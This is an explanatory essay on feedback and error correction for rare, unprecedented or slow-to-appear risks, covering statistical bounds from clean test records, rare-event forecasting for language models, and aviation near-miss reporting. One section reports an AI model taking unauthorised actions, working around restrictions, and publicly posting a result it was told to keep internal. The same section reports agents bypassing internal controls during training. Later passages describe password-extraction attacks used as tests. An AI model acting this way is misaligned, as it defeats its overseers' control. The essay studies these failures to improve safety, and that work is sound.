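# Feedback and error correction when risks are rare, unprecedented or slow to appear

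## What learning from failure requires

In trial and error, a person or an organisation acts, observes what goes wrong and adjusts the next attempt. Much of modern safety depends on it. Aircraft designers, drug regulators and chemical manufacturers have all learned from products that failed, and social scientists who study decision making generally regard trial and error as unavoidable in complex matters, because even careful planning leaves too much uncertain at the start. But the method requires failures to learn from, and some risks rarely produce them. Other risks have never produced a failure, or cause harm that nobody can see until decades after exposure, and a few could do so much damage that nobody would be able to try again.

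Trial and error works through a feedback loop in which an action has effects, someone observes them, and the observation changes the next action. In *Averting Catastrophe*, a study of how the United States regulated five risky technologies, Morone and Woodhouse (1988) describe a cycle in which regulators set a policy, observe its effects, try to correct the undesired ones, observe the new outcome and correct again. John Sterman, in *Learning in and about complex systems*, adds that people who learn this way revise the mental models behind their decisions as well as the decisions themselves. The purpose of the loop is error correction, which means finding that a belief, a design or a policy is wrong and changing it. An organisation that files incident reports for years but changes nothing has feedback without error correction.

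### Six conditions

American fruit growers discovered and corrected a mistake in their use of pesticides in the late nineteenth century. Soon after inorganic pesticides came into use in the 1870s, beekeepers noticed damage to their bees. Orchardists were sceptical at first but had reason to listen, since their crops depended on pollination. Early entomologists then tested the effect by enclosing a tree and its bees in netting and spraying the tree as usual. A high percentage of the bees died. Morone and Woodhouse report that by the 1890s agricultural advisers were telling farmers not to spray until the trees had finished blossoming, and that orchardists quickly followed this advice.

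A good deal had to be in place for this to work. Enough bees died for a pattern to show. The beekeepers noticed, and the netted tree tied the deaths to the spray. The damage appeared soon after the spraying began, and farmers could still change their habits at the price of waiting for the blossom to fall. The next season's spraying was also much like the last, so the lesson held. Stated generally, people can learn from failures that:

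1. occur often enough to form a pattern;
2. come to the notice of someone who can act;
3. lead back to a cause;
4. arrive before too many people have met the hazard;
5. leave the means of correction intact;
6. resemble the failures still to come.

Morone and Woodhouse offer a shorter list, arguing that trial and error works well when errors are bearably mild and intelligible feedback arrives fairly promptly. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who came from rival schools of thought about intuition, reached a similar view of individual judgment. In *Conditions for intuitive expertise* (2009), they concluded that the quality of an expert's intuition depends on how predictable the environment is and on whether the expert has had a chance to learn its regularities. The longer list is useful because one condition can fail while the others hold.

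The most obvious requirement is that failures happen often enough to learn from. Nuclear regulators in the 1980s wanted to know how likely a severe reactor accident was. Only operating experience could verify the analysts' estimates, but the probabilities were so low that experience helped little.

Failures can be hard to notice. Some years before the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, a problem similar to the flaw that set it off had appeared at another American reactor, Davis-Besse. The information reached the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission but apparently was overlooked among other reports; the agency receives thousands a year about minor mishaps and flaws. People also hide failures. *Learning from Failure Is Like Learning from Unsolicited Advice*, a psychology paper, cites evidence that teachers share their successes but keep their failures private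 even when sharing is anonymous. Other failures never become visible. A firm that hires only applicants with high test scores cannot find out how those it rejected would have done.

That hiring example comes from *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015), which also describes a physician in a New York hospital in the early twentieth century who was famous for diagnosing typhoid before anyone else could. He felt each patient's tongue, predicted typhoid, and was always right, because his own hands were carrying the infection from patient to patient. He had plenty of feedback, but it misled him about the cause. Hogarth and colleagues call a setting "wicked" when feedback is poor, misleading or missing, and "kind" when it is accurate and abundant.

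Orchards also illustrate the problem of timing. While the beekeepers' complaint was still making its way to the farmers, arsenic from the same class of pesticides was building up in the soil. Farmers saw larger usable harvests straight away and kept spraying. By the 1920s the soil in some orchards held up to 600 parts per million of arsenic, more than forty times the natural amount, and newly planted trees were hard to keep alive. A few early tests had given cause for concern, but more reassuring ones got wider publicity. Morone and Woodhouse nonetheless judge that the long lag slowed learning without preventing it, and that most Americans were safer from pesticides in the 1980s than a generation or two earlier.

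Noticing a failure early and understanding it is of limited use if nobody can change course. As the technology scholar David Collingridge put it in 1980, "when change is easy the need for it cannot be foreseen" (quoted in Pidgeon, 2024). By the time the need is apparent, change is expensive and slow because policies, supply chains and technologies have adapted to the original choice. Pidgeon suggests favoring reversible decisions and continuing to monitor for emerging hazards.

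The last requirement is transfer, the degree to which lessons from one setting hold in another. Hogarth and colleagues treat all inference as involving two settings, one where people learn and one where they apply what they learned, and they attribute many errors to a mismatch between the two. If a local university lowers its admission standards and a hiring firm does not realise it, the firm will misjudge new graduates by relying on its experience with earlier ones. American nuclear power had the same problem. Several vendors sold several generations of reactor to dozens of utilities and partly tailored each one to its site, so a flaw in one reactor often revealed little about the others. The French came close to having one vendor, one design and one customer, so they could learn more from each mishap.

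### A loop that closed

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes problems with a general-purpose AI model built to work by itself for very long periods. OpenAI allowed limited, monitored use of the model inside the company. During that use, the model took actions that nobody had authorised, and in some cases it worked around restrictions to finish a task. OpenAI's existing pre-deployment tests had not captured this behaviour.

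OpenAI paused access to the model. Its staff turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to hold on to its instructions over long runs, and gave users a better view of what it was doing. They also built a monitor that reviews a whole session, because steps that each look acceptable can together produce a result no user would approve. To check the monitor, they replayed a small set of the situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. The company then restored limited access and, several weeks later, had observed no further serious circumvention.

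The model's persistence produced the failures and helped make them common enough for a small trial to find. A model that keeps trying where earlier models gave up has more opportunities to do something unwanted. OpenAI gives examples but no rate, so it is unclear how common the failures were.

Monitoring revealed the failures, and in one case the model's comments to the user described what it was doing and why. A model that disclosed less would have been harder to catch. People outside OpenAI can also learn from failures only if the company discloses them, and its record on disclosure is less consistent. According to CNA's September 2026 report *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*, the company acknowledged some other incidents only after third parties had made them public. It had known about one of them and chosen not to disclose it, on the grounds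 that the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

OpenAI addressed one cause of the failures when it found that its models remembered instructions less well over long runs and that training this ability helped. But in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, a commentary on the episode, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that the deeper fault is a model willing to override its instructions whenever that helps it complete the task, and that catching each attempt is not a lasting solution. Iteration works, he writes, if developers use it to find the underlying problem, but leads to trouble later if they use it to patch symptoms. The objection has some force, because a monitor limits the effects of the fault without removing it.

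Limited access kept exposure small, but one effect reached people outside the company. The model posted a research result publicly when its instructions were to report it only internally. OpenAI closed the posting quickly, but other people had already seen the result and were building on it in their own work. Nothing in the account suggests that this hurt anyone, but it could not be undone. Otherwise, OpenAI was well placed to correct problems because it could switch off access and was dealing with an internal tool at an early stage, when, in Collingridge's terms, change is still easy.

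The evidence is weakest on whether lessons from past failures transfer to new situations. OpenAI reports that improving the model on tests drawn from real incidents made it behave more safely in actual use, so the lessons carried over at least that far. However, the replay used situations that had already gone wrong, and a few weeks without incident can rule out only failures common enough to appear in that time. In the same month, OpenAI disclosed what it called "an unprecedented cyber incident", in which, CNA reports, its agents bypassed internal controls during training. Safeguards built from failures in everyday use may not cover failures in training. By November the company was describing protections for both, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* begins with containing models during research, before deployment.

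### Rare, unprecedented and slow failures

The long-running model's failures were early, visible and mostly reversible. With many hazards, failures appear later, are harder to see or are harder to reverse. The political economist Charles Lindblom made the classic case for improving policy through small corrections, which he called "muddling through". According to *Muddling-Through and Deep Learning for Managing Large-Scale Uncertain Risks*, sparse, delayed, uncertain or incomplete feedback undermines this approach.

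A rare failure is a failure of a known kind whose probability per use is too low for ordinary testing to show it. Reading messages while driving is an example. If the habit causes one crash in 50,000 trips, a driver who does it on 700 trips a year would wait about seventy years, on average, for the first crash. Until then, every safe arrival makes the habit look harmless. The feedback works, but it comes too rarely for the driver to learn from it. A road authority that sees millions of trips gets far more of these signals, which is why pooling records helps so much with rare failures.

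An unprecedented failure is of a kind that nobody has ever observed, so there are no records to pool. Parents face a similar problem when they leave a baby who has never rolled over on a bed. Months of safe afternoons reveal very little about the afternoon on which she learns to roll. The comparison is imperfect because other parents could have warned them, while nobody anywhere has seen a truly unprecedented failure. Such a failure need not be improbable, since a fall is quite likely once the baby can roll. Rarity refers to how probable a failure is, not to whether it has happened before. If a new product has a common fault, the resulting failure is likely but still unprecedented on the first day of sale.

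A slow harm becomes visible long after the exposure that caused it, and the time between the two is its latency. A teenager who plays loud music through headphones every night hears well enough the next morning and may notice the damage only in middle age. The signals of such a harm can be plentiful and clear, but they come too late. If the latency is twenty years and a thousand people take up the habit each year, about twenty thousand will have taken it up before the first of them notices anything.

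### Irrecoverable failures

Whether a failure is rare, unprecedented or slow to appear affects the feedback people need to learn from it, while irrecoverability affects what they can do once they have that feedback. A failure is irrecoverable if no further attempt or repair is possible. Someone who deletes the only copy of the family photographs knows at once what happened and why, and has learned to keep backups, but cannot recover the photographs.

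People can learn from a failure even when its victims cannot recover from it. After a fatal car crash, investigators can study the wreck, and other drivers may be safer as a result. Such learning becomes impossible only when everyone who might have learned from the failure is among its victims. Arguments about having a single attempt concern this case.

A risk can have any one of the four properties without the others, or several together. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) treats two of them as separate criteria for deciding which AI capabilities the company should prepare for in advance. The risk should be plausible, measurable and severe, it should be "net new", and it should be "instantaneous or irremediable". The failures of the long-running model were new and mostly repairable, so they would meet the "net new" criterion but not the last one. The word "instantaneous"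 also covers harm that arrives too fast for anyone to interrupt, even if they could repair it afterwards.

Nuclear waste has several of these properties at once. Morone and Woodhouse call its disposal the most extreme example of delayed feedback, because some consequences might not appear for hundreds or thousands of years. Leaking waste could also contaminate underground drinking water, and because aquifers can take centuries to regenerate, the damage would be close to irrecoverable for the people who depend on them. When they wrote, American engineers were still designing the deep repositories meant to hold radioactive waste, so a leak from one would also have been unprecedented.

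Learning from failure is especially hard when harm is both slow to appear and impossible to recover from. In *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, Liski and Salanié model a society that pushes an accumulating quantity to levels nobody has tried before, with climate change as one application. Reaching a new level may trigger a catastrophe, but only after a delay of unknown length, so past experiments may have already set one in motion before anything goes wrong. They call this the legacy of the past, and estimate it from prior beliefs and the history of the levels reached. The best policy in their model depends on that legacy, and can involve halting the experiment for a time and resuming later.

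## Rare failures and what a clean record shows

People who test a product for long enough will eventually see its rare failures, but they usually have to stop before then. They are left with a clean record, which is a history of operation or testing with no observed failure of the kind in question. A short calculation from this record gives a plausible upper limit on the failure rate, although the record cannot prove that the rate is zero.

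### The rule of three

Suppose that a product has the same probability p of failing every time someone uses it, and that one use has no effect on the next. The chance that a single test passes is 1 − p, and the chance that n tests in a row all pass is (1 − p)^n. If p were high, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. Statisticians commonly draw the line at one chance in twenty, so they look for the value of p at which a clean run of this length has a probability of only 5%:

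(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure probability after n independent tests without a failure, and statisticians call it the rule of three. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

The driver who reads messages at the wheel makes about 7,000 trips in ten years. If none of them ends in a crash, we can rule out crash rates above about one in 2,300 trips. A driver with ten times the risk, one crash in 5,000 trips, would still have about a one-in-four chance of driving for ten years without a crash.

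The bound matters more when a product has many users. A developer who runs a million tests of an AI model and sees no failure can put the failure probability below about three in a million. If people then use the model a billion times a day, the bound allows up to 3,000 failures a day. That volume is realistic: *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT alone. The true number of failures may be far below 3,000, or zero. But a model that would fail 300 times a day still has about a three in four chance of passing all million tests. To lower the bound to one failure a day, the developer would need three billion tests without a failure, equal to three days of public use.

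The tests also have to be independent. If a program generates a million prompts by swapping words in a single template, a model may pass them all for the same reason, and the results would then provide much less evidence than a million independent tests.

### How much the prior matters

The rule of three puts a ceiling on the failure rate, but calculating the probability that the next use will fail requires a prior, which is a belief about the failure rate held before the tests. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace calculated this probability for someone who starts by treating every failure probability p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, this person weights each value of p by (1 − p)^n, the chance that it would have produced the clean run, and takes the average. The average is 1/(n + 2), so the next trial succeeds with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2),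 a result known as Laplace's rule of succession. After a million clean tests, the rule gives a failure probability of about one in a million, or roughly 1,000 failures in a billion uses.

Other priors give very different answers from the same tests. The table compares Laplace's prior with two alternatives.

| Belief before the tests | Expected failures per billion uses, before testing | Expected failures per billion uses, after a million clean tests |
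|---|---|---|
| Every failure probability from 0 to 1 is equally likely | 500 million | 1,000 |
| Even odds that failure is impossible; otherwise as in the first row | 250 million | 0.001 |
| Even odds that failure is impossible or that it happens once in ten million uses | 50 | 48 |

In the second row, the person who allowed that failure might be impossible becomes nearly certain that it is, because her prior put most of the remaining probability on high failure rates, which the tests ruled out. In the third row, the tests change almost nothing. A product that fails once in ten million uses would pass a million tests about nine times in ten, so passing them is hardly evidence against that rate. Anyone who claims a very low risk when no failures have occurred is relying heavily on what they believed beforehand.

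Littlewood and Strigini (1993) made the same point about safety-critical computers in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. If an observer with no useful prior knowledge watches a program run for a time t₀ without failing, the probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is t₀/(t₀ + t). A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. An observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a billion hours without failing must first watch it run that long without failing. A much shorter test is enough only for an observer who already believed the program was that reliable. In one of their examples, the requirement is even odds of surviving a million hours and the test lasts a thousand, so the observer essentially has to start out believing that the program meets the requirement.

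Such a belief might be justified if the developer's methods had a good history. Littlewood and Strigini apply Laplace's rule to this argument as well. If a development method has produced ten highly reliable products out of ten, the chance that the eleventh falls short is still one in twelve. Even that estimate is optimistic, because few developers know whether their earlier products were that reliable, and nobody has a good measure of how similar two pieces of software are. Combining a good development history with a long clean test gives more confidence than either alone, but in their analysis the improvement is not dramatic.

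Engineers in other fields often have better grounds for a strong prior than software engineers do. They can build a part to carry far more load than it will bear in use, and can reasonably expect a beam that holds ten tonnes to hold five. Software usually lacks this continuity. It fails on particular combinations of events, and there may be no single quantity, like load, that a tester can increase to make failure more likely.

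### Proving very high reliability

Littlewood and Strigini report that the most frequently quoted requirement, from civil aviation, is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The limit is this low for a practical reason. Even at that rate, they note, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over a thirty-year life, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

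The rule of three applies to hours of operation as well as to separate tests, so demonstrating a rate below one failure per billion hours with 95% confidence takes about three billion hours without a failure. That would take one computer running continuously about 340,000 years, or a thousand computers about 340 years, and a single failure in that time would invalidate the demonstration.

Butler and Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), starting from a stricter requirement, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure on a ten-hour flight. They calculated that testers would wait, on average, over a million years to see the first failure with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. Fault-tolerant flight systems cost so much that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

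One way around the problem is to fix each bug as it appears, plot how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend. In data from an earlier experiment, one program's probability of failing on a given input fell from 98% after programmers removed the first bug to less than 0.1% after they removed the sixth. Extending that trend, Butler and Finelli estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aviation target, and that finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. The estimate also assumes that the trend continues far beyond the data.

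Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down because programmers find and remove the bugs that cause frequent failures first, leaving the ones that rarely cause failures. In tests of a military-style command and control system, total testing time rose almost twelvefold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold. In data on some large software systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Fixes can also introduce new faults, and the only way to be confident that a fix has not done so is another long clean run.

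Another approach is to have several teams write the same program separately and use the output that most versions agree on. If three versions each fail once in a million runs, and their failures are independent, two of them will very rarely fail on the same run. At one run per second, Butler and Finelli put the chance of a system failure in an hour at about one in a hundred million. Without independence, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1%. Experiments give little reason to assume independence. When Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of one program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, perhaps because some inputs are hard for every programmer to handle. Testing can't settle the matter for very reliable systems either. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, engineers who assume independence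 would expect the versions to fail together about once in ten billion hours, when the true rate is once in ten million. A hundred years of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and the engineers would take that as support for their assumption.

The one exception is a system that rarely has to act, which may be testable because the number of inputs matters more than the number of hours. If a system receives one input a day in use and can process a test input in a tenth of a second, the million years of testing shrink to about sixteen months. Flight controls gain nothing from this because they already process ten or more inputs a second in use.

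The same arithmetic applies to driverless cars, at a lower level of reliability. *Driving to Safety* (2016), by Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, starts from the American road death rate of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A company would have to drive its cars 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that they are at least that safe. This would take a hundred cars twelve and a half years, averaging 25 miles an hour day and night. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would be very likely to fail the test, because it would average three deaths over that distance. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Minor crashes and near misses can provide useful data sooner if someone can establish how they relate to deaths.

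Very reliable systems do exist. The Bell telephone switches in the United States reportedly met a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the evidence came from many copies in service over a long time, and regulators have to decide before a product enters service. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, one part of the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for software at its most demanding safety level, while another part states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Butler and Finelli saw two options, to accept a lower standard of reliability or to stop asking for experimental proof, and found neither very appealing.

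### Forecasting from the worst test results

Developers of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can run tests far more cheaply than makers of flight computers can, but standard test sets contain only hundreds or thousands of queries, while a popular model receives billions a day. However, developers can also measure how close each query came to producing a failure, which a simple count of passes and failures leaves out.

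*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses this extra information. A language model's output is partly random, so the same query can produce different replies. A query that gets a refusal 999 times may get dangerous instructions the next time. The paper defines a query's elicitation probability as the chance that a reply to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A test set can therefore show differences in risk between queries even if no reply in the test was harmful.

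Most of the danger comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities, so the forecast focuses on this tail of the distribution. Suppose that in a test set of 1,000 queries, about one query in a hundred has an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and about one in a thousand reaches one in ten thousand (10⁻⁴). Going ten times further into the tail cuts the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and the forecast assumes that each further factor of ten cuts the remaining exponent by a third. At one query in 10,000 the exponent is then about 2.7, and at one in 100,000 it is about 1.8, or a probability of about 1.7%. Although no query in the test came near that probability, the developer would expect the worst of 100,000 queries to succeed about one time in sixty.

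In practice the researchers fit a straight line to ten points rather than two. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), and take the ten highest scores in the test set. They plot each of these scores against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high, and fit the line by least squares. Extending the line to one query in n gives the expected worst score among n queries, which they convert back into a probability. They use a straight line because of a result from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values in large samples follow one of three patterns, and one of these, the Gumbel pattern, produces a nearly straight line on this scale.

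The researchers can use the same line to forecast how many queries will exceed a chosen level of danger and how likely a whole deployment is to produce at least one harmful reply. That likelihood can be high even when each query is fairly safe. If each of 100,000 queries has a one-in-50,000 chance of a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 86%.

To check the method, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances and tested several versions of Claude, Anthropic's language model. From samples of 100 to 1,000 queries, they forecast the worst query among 10,000 to 90,000. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across sample sizes, the figure was 72%, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about a factor of fifty.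 If those two figures describe the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by more than three orders of magnitude on average.

A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, did worse, with an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also gave an underestimate 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight line. Underestimates are the more dangerous error because they could lead a developer to release a model that is not ready.

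Most of these tests calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence. This takes little compute, but a model can give the same dangerous information in many wordings. In a smaller trial, the researchers sampled complete replies and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts correctly predicted 75% of the time whether the worst query would succeed more than half the time. The researchers also tested whether different instructions would lead a model to choose power-seeking or self-preserving answers. The forecasts remained fairly accurate, though only on multiple-choice questions. No trial went beyond a thousandfold increase in scale, so a forecast from thousands of queries to billions would go well beyond the tested range.

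### Inputs that the test set lacks

Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, tried the same forecasting method on real prompts from WildChat, a collection of conversations between people and chatbots. For prompts labeled toxic in the collection, they measured the probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged in size from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

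Noise is an unlikely explanation for a forecast that is too low. Chance affects which queries get the highest scores, but Schwarzer and Niekum show that when the line is fitted to ten points, this noise makes the forecast too high on average. The forecast can be too low if scores climb faster than a straight line as queries become rarer, and this error grows the further the line is extended. It can also be too low if later use includes a rare kind of query that the test set happens to lack. In an example Schwarzer and Niekum chose to illustrate a large error, a forecast from 250 test prompts was 1.8 orders of magnitude too low for the worst of another 2,050 prompts.

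Researchers built an artificial example to isolate the effect of leaving one kind of query out of a test set. They gave a model a secret password, told it never to reveal it, and wrote prompts that tried to extract it. About three prompts in every 935 were much stronger attacks that a computer search had tuned against that model. A test set of 44 prompts has about an 87% chance of containing none of these, while the other 891 almost always include at least one. A line fitted only to the ordinary prompts describes them correctly but misses the stronger attacks.

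A better forecasting method would not solve this problem. If a model's scores on common queries carry little information about its scores on a rare kind, no method that uses only the common queries can predict the scores on the rare ones. The weights of a thousand lift passengers can help an engineer estimate the weight of the heaviest passenger in a million, but not the weight of a piano that someone moves in the lift.

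Schwarzer and Niekum therefore trained the model to be easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of queries into a small test sample and a larger set standing in for real use, used the sample to forecast the worst risk scores in the larger set, and adjusted the model to reduce the forecast error. This is risky because a model can become more predictable by becoming uniformly dangerous. In one run without protection against this, the highest probability of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method guards against it by blocking the parts of each training step that push a risk score up.

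Training cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 in the password game, on passwords the model had not trained on, and by a factor of 14 in a simulated maze with rare traps. The researchers had designed both of these artificial settings so that the original forecast would fail. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, leaving the typical error at a little over half its former size, and improved the forecast for 33 of 40 new sets of prompts. The researchers' first attempts on these prompts had collapsed the models' replies, which they fixed by applying the constraint on ordinary behaviour at a different point in the reply.

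Retraining is worthwhile mainly when developers need many later forecasts from small samples, because training requires risk scores for sets as large as the deployment they want to forecast. A model might also learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for example by leaking the password later in its reply. To check for this, Schwarzer and Niekum sampled 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models. The original model leaked the password in 388 replies and the retrained model in none.

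### Sampling rare replies more efficiently

All these forecasts need the elicitation probability of each query, which takes many samples to measure when harmful replies are rare. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) show how much harmful behavior can be missed with only a few samples. They gave 313 harmful requests to several safety-trained models. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully when it gave only its most likely reply, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it replied 10,000 times to each.

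Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to reduce the number of samples needed. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful replies more often, and correct for the alteration. If the altered model was 5,000 times more likely than the original to write a particular reply, that reply counts as one five-thousandth of an occurrence. The resulting estimates matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and about 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities near one in ten thousand. The method requires access to the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so outsiders cannot use it on most commercial models.

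Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They generate many replies in parallel, pause at intervals, and make extra copies of the unfinished replies that seem to be heading towards the rare outcome. Each copy carries a smaller weight, so the final estimate is correct on average. The developer can reuse the same samples after widening the definition of harm. In one test of this reuse, the estimates from two rival methods fell about 60% below the true value, while most versions of the new method stayed within a few per cent. The reduction in samples compared with brute force can be modest. On one prompt where the rare outcome had a probability near one in 80,000, the best versions needed about half as many samples, and individual runs still varied by more than the size of the estimate.

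In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) borrowed a technique that physicists use to simulate rare events in molecules. Their program cuts a finished text at a random point, has the model write a new ending, and tends to keep endings that bring the text closer to the outcome of interest. They used it to search for unusually hard-to-read text from a very small model trained on children's stories. With a similar amount of computation, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. The extreme cases often repeated one syllable dozens of times. The basic version needs only the model's replies, so outsiders could use it.

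Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, studied a different source of rarity. They fixed how the model chooses each word and asked how often a random input would lead it to a particular word, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Methods that searched for such inputs often found none and returned an estimate of zero. An older method that recombined pieces of the model's internal activity usually gave estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest words. Their own method was closer to the truth on average, but the size of its errors varied widely from word to word. Which method scored best depended on how heavily the scoring penalized underestimates. Someone checking for a catastrophic failure may reasonably prefer the older method because it tends to overestimate.

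### When use stops resembling the tests

All of these calculations, from the rule of three to the sampling methods, assume that future use resembles the tests. Jones and colleagues formally assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution and differ only in number. Littlewood and Strigini apply the same condition to software testing and point out that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another. The newer sampling methods estimate risk for a particular prompt or a specified set of inputs, so their results apply to real use only to the extent that those inputs resemble it.

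Small differences between inputs can matter a lot. Angell and colleagues had another AI model reword harmful requests without trying to trick the model under test. One rewording raised the estimated chance that the model Phi-4 would give a harmful reply from about five in a trillion to more than one in a thousand. When Schwarzer and Niekum drew the test sample in the password game only from the mildest family of prompts, the squared forecast error more than quadrupled. They also prove that two sets of inputs can be almost identical by standard statistical measures yet have very different worst cases in a large enough deployment. They dealt with the shift in the password game by retraining, but only because they had examples of the later prompts to train on.

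Real use also changes for ordinary reasons. People find new tasks for a product as it improves, and attackers change their methods when the old ones stop working. Developers also update their products, so part of the clean record comes from a version nobody uses any more.

Testing on a sample of real use reduces the mismatch. Jones and colleagues also suggest repeating the forecast during deployment, using scores from live queries. This would pick up gradual changes in how people use a model, but it would not warn of a new kind of query before someone sends one, or correct a mistake in the risk model itself, such as a score that measures the wrong behaviour.

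## Near misses and the record of survivors

Commercial airlines now have so few accidents that waiting for the next one is a poor way to learn. The Flight Safety Foundation's *LAO Concept Note 1* (2022) describes the industry as becoming a victim of its own success. Airline safety staff therefore spend much of their time on near misses, events that could have become serious failures but did not. Near misses are much more common than accidents and do far less harm, but they are easy to misread because an event that ended well can look like proof that the system works.

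In *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer*, March, Sproull and Tamuz (1991) asked how organisations learn when they have only one example of an event, or none. An organisation can study a single event in detail by collecting what each person saw and comparing several interpretations. It can also study near misses and imagine how events might have gone if some detail had been different. March and colleagues recognised that near misses are ambiguous. When two aircraft nearly collide, an airline can conclude that a collision is a real danger or that its crews know how to avoid one.

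Counting near misses as well as accidents can add a lot of information. A Georgetown University news story on airline near misses describes a month of surveillance at four airports, during which no two aircraft collided on a taxiway. At John F. Kennedy airport in New York, aircraft came within three seconds of a possible collision eight times in 148,883 interactions. By the rule of three, the absence of collisions shows only that the collision rate is probably below one in 50,000 interactions. Near misses happened about once in 18,600 interactions, so if one in a thousand of them ended in a collision, the collision rate would be about one in 19 million. The one-in-a-thousand figure is invented for this example, but any estimate of the collision rate from near misses needs a figure for how often they end in collisions.

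### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit Mount Weather in Virginia on its approach to Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board (Hooey 2021, *NASA Aviation Safety Reporting System*). The pilots had misunderstood an ambiguous response from air traffic controllers. According to AOPA, an association of American aircraft owners and pilots, another airline had already had a similar near miss but had warned only its own pilots.

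The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then asked NASA to run a reporting system for the whole industry. It opened in April 1976. NASA's *CALLBACK* lists four design principles: reporting should be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent of the regulator. A pilot who misheard a controller and corrected the mistake in time may be the only person who knows about it, and she has little reason to tell an agency that could suspend her licence.

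*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) calls this the gold standard for voluntary reporting run by an agency that is not a regulator. It points out that systems rarely both collect lessons and punish those responsible, because the prospect of a fine discourages people from reporting. An industry that wants both may need two systems.

The number of reports has grown from about 400 a month when the reporting system began to 8,841 a month in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Reports have increased even though flying has become safer. AOPA reports that the rate of fatal accidents fell by about 65%, to one in nearly 4.5 million departures, and gives the system much of the credit, although so much else in aviation has changed that it is hard to tell how much the system contributed. The reports also can't be used to measure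 how often a hazard occurs because, as AOPA notes in an article on flight training, people choose whether to submit them.

Many near misses are never reported because nobody notices them. An LSE review of Carl Macrae's book *Close Calls* contrasts a Boeing 747 that cleared a hotel near Heathrow by a few feet in 1989 with a controller who almost confuses two call signs. The 747 sent hotel guests screaming into the street, but the call-sign incident could pass for an ordinary moment at work. The reports that do arrive can be repetitive. *Motivations for Incident Reporting*, a chapter on why organisations build reporting systems, warns that many submissions only remind operators of hazards they already understand but find difficult to avoid, and that the money spent on reporting might do more good if it paid for safety improvements.

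### When a near miss is informative

A near miss is informative about an accident when the two share a causal path, meaning that the near miss went through some of the steps that would lead to the accident before something stopped it. Investigators can then ask what stopped it and how often that protection would fail. In a simple model,

accident rate = near-miss rate × probability that a near miss becomes an accident.

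The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has used this reasoning since 1979 in its Accident Sequence Precursor programme. When something goes wrong at a reactor, analysts enter the equipment failures into a model of the plant and calculate the chance that the remaining safeguards would also have failed and let the core overheat. They call the event a precursor if the chance is at least one in a million, and a significant precursor if at least one in a thousand. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten a cavity through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold back the pressure. The lining had not leaked, but the analysts put the chance of core damage at about six in a thousand.

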